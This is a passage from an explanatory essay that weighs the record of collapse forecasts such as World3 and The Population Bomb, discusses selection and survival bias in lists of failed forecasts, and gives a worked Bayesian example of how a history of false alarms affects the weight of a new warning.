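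The last column has received too little attention. Real food supply per person was still rising, so the minus signs mean that food supply in all four scenarios was already falling. Each scenario's level was within 15% of the data, which counted as a good match, but the direction of change was wrong. The multiples exaggerate the gap because the real change was small, but their signs are still correct.

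*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) refitted 35 of the model's parameters to about 50 years of data. In the refitted model, collapse occurs between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out. The average error is 18% smaller than in the business-as-usual scenario. But the new model fits the data on resources, the supposed cause of the collapse, less well, and its error for human welfare is twice as large. One of the new parameters puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, which is impossible.

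Nebel and colleagues say that their refitted World3 model is valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because a collapse would change the economic relationships it assumes, and they caution against relying on the timing of its peaks. The 2025 essay *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* nevertheless uses their results to suggest that forecasting a collapse is becoming like forecasting the path of a tropical storm. Meteorologists have tracked thousands of storms to the end, but nobody has observed the decline that World3 projects. The period that Nebel's team gave runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge their forecast fully, but manufacturing was still growing by 2.7% in 2025.

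According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), defenders of World3 reply that its exact settings don't matter much because most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. When Turner repeated a test in which critics had changed three parameters by 10%, collapse still occurred, but later. This shows that collapse is built into the model's structure, much as recovery is built into DICE, but it doesn't show whether the world has the same structure.

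The standard run first proved wrong about fossil fuels, which by about 1990 were clearly more plentiful than the model had assumed. Jørgen Randers, one of the model's creators, came to expect that pollution would end growth instead. Turner's version then got the timing wrong. The basic claim is that growth in the use of materials must stop by about 2070 unless society changes, and that date is still more than forty years away.

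### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People remember these forecasts because they were dramatic and wrong. A fair record would also include disasters that experts missed or underestimated, and there have been many:

- In 1974 chemists warned that industrial gases would slowly thin the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, which nobody had forecast.
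- Canadian government scientists overestimated the cod off Newfoundland during the 1980s. The stock collapsed, and a fishing ban in 1992 put about 30,000 people out of work.
- Few specialists foresaw the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Russian output then fell by about 40%, one of the largest economic collapses ever in peacetime.

Economists' ordinary forecasts are also too optimistic, since they miss almost all recessions a year ahead. *The Limits to Growth* was itself too hopeful about climate. Meadows and colleagues expected the rise in carbon dioxide to stop if nuclear power replaced fossil fuels, and hoped it would do so "before it has had any measurable ecological or climatological effect". They put emissions at about 20 billion tonnes a year, and emissions reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. The book also quotes an optimist of the time who thought humanity could end hunger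 within "a decade or two", but hundreds of millions of people are still undernourished.

Survival is another source of bias. If industrial civilisation had collapsed in 1990, few people would now be compiling lists of failed forecasts, so such lists will almost always make collapse look like a false alarm. The 58 years without a collapse since *The Population Bomb* are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The chance of getting through 58 years is about 56% if the annual risk of collapse is 1% and about 99% if it is 0.01%, so survival is less than twice as likely at the lower risk.

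Some warnings also fail because people act on them. The ozone layer is the clearest example, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were damaging it and it is now slowly recovering. But a forecaster who uses this defence must show that the warning came first, that it led to the action and that the action prevented the harm. Ehrlich's forecast fails this test because India had imported 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book came out, and he had said that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". Earlier fears of hunger helped motivate the plant breeders, though, so warnings in general deserve some credit.

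### How much a poor record should count

A record of false alarms makes the next alarm less informative, but it doesn't make disaster less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other evidence puts the chance of some collapse at 10%, and that forecasters would give a warning in 90% of cases where a collapse was really coming. What their warning adds depends on how often they also warn when nothing is coming:

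| Share of safe cases in which they warn anyway | Chance of collapse after a warning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, forecasters warn just as often when there is no danger as when there is, so a warning leaves the chance of danger at 10%. Someone who dismisses a risk because Ehrlich was wrong is mistakenly treating the new warning as if it lowered that chance. Ehrlich's error is at most a reason to ignore the new forecaster's word. It doesn't weaken separate evidence, such as measurements of a weakening ice sheet.

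A new forecast also deserves less confidence if it repeats the step that made earlier ones fail. Past failures are strong evidence against forecasts that set a date for collapse, or that multiply the number of people in danger by a trend and assume those people won't respond. They are much weaker evidence against the physical trends the forecasts relied on, since population and carbon dioxide did keep rising.

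The market response that proved Ehrlich wrong may also be weaker for climate change. When grain or copper runs short, its price rises, and farmers and miners can profit by supplying more. But the buildup of carbon dioxide in the air doesn't make coal more expensive to burn unless a government taxes the emissions. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, counting the untaxed harm the fuels do, amount to 6.4% of world GDP. If warming causes poor harvests, markets will still help people adapt, as they did in the 1970s, but they give people much less incentive to stop the warming.
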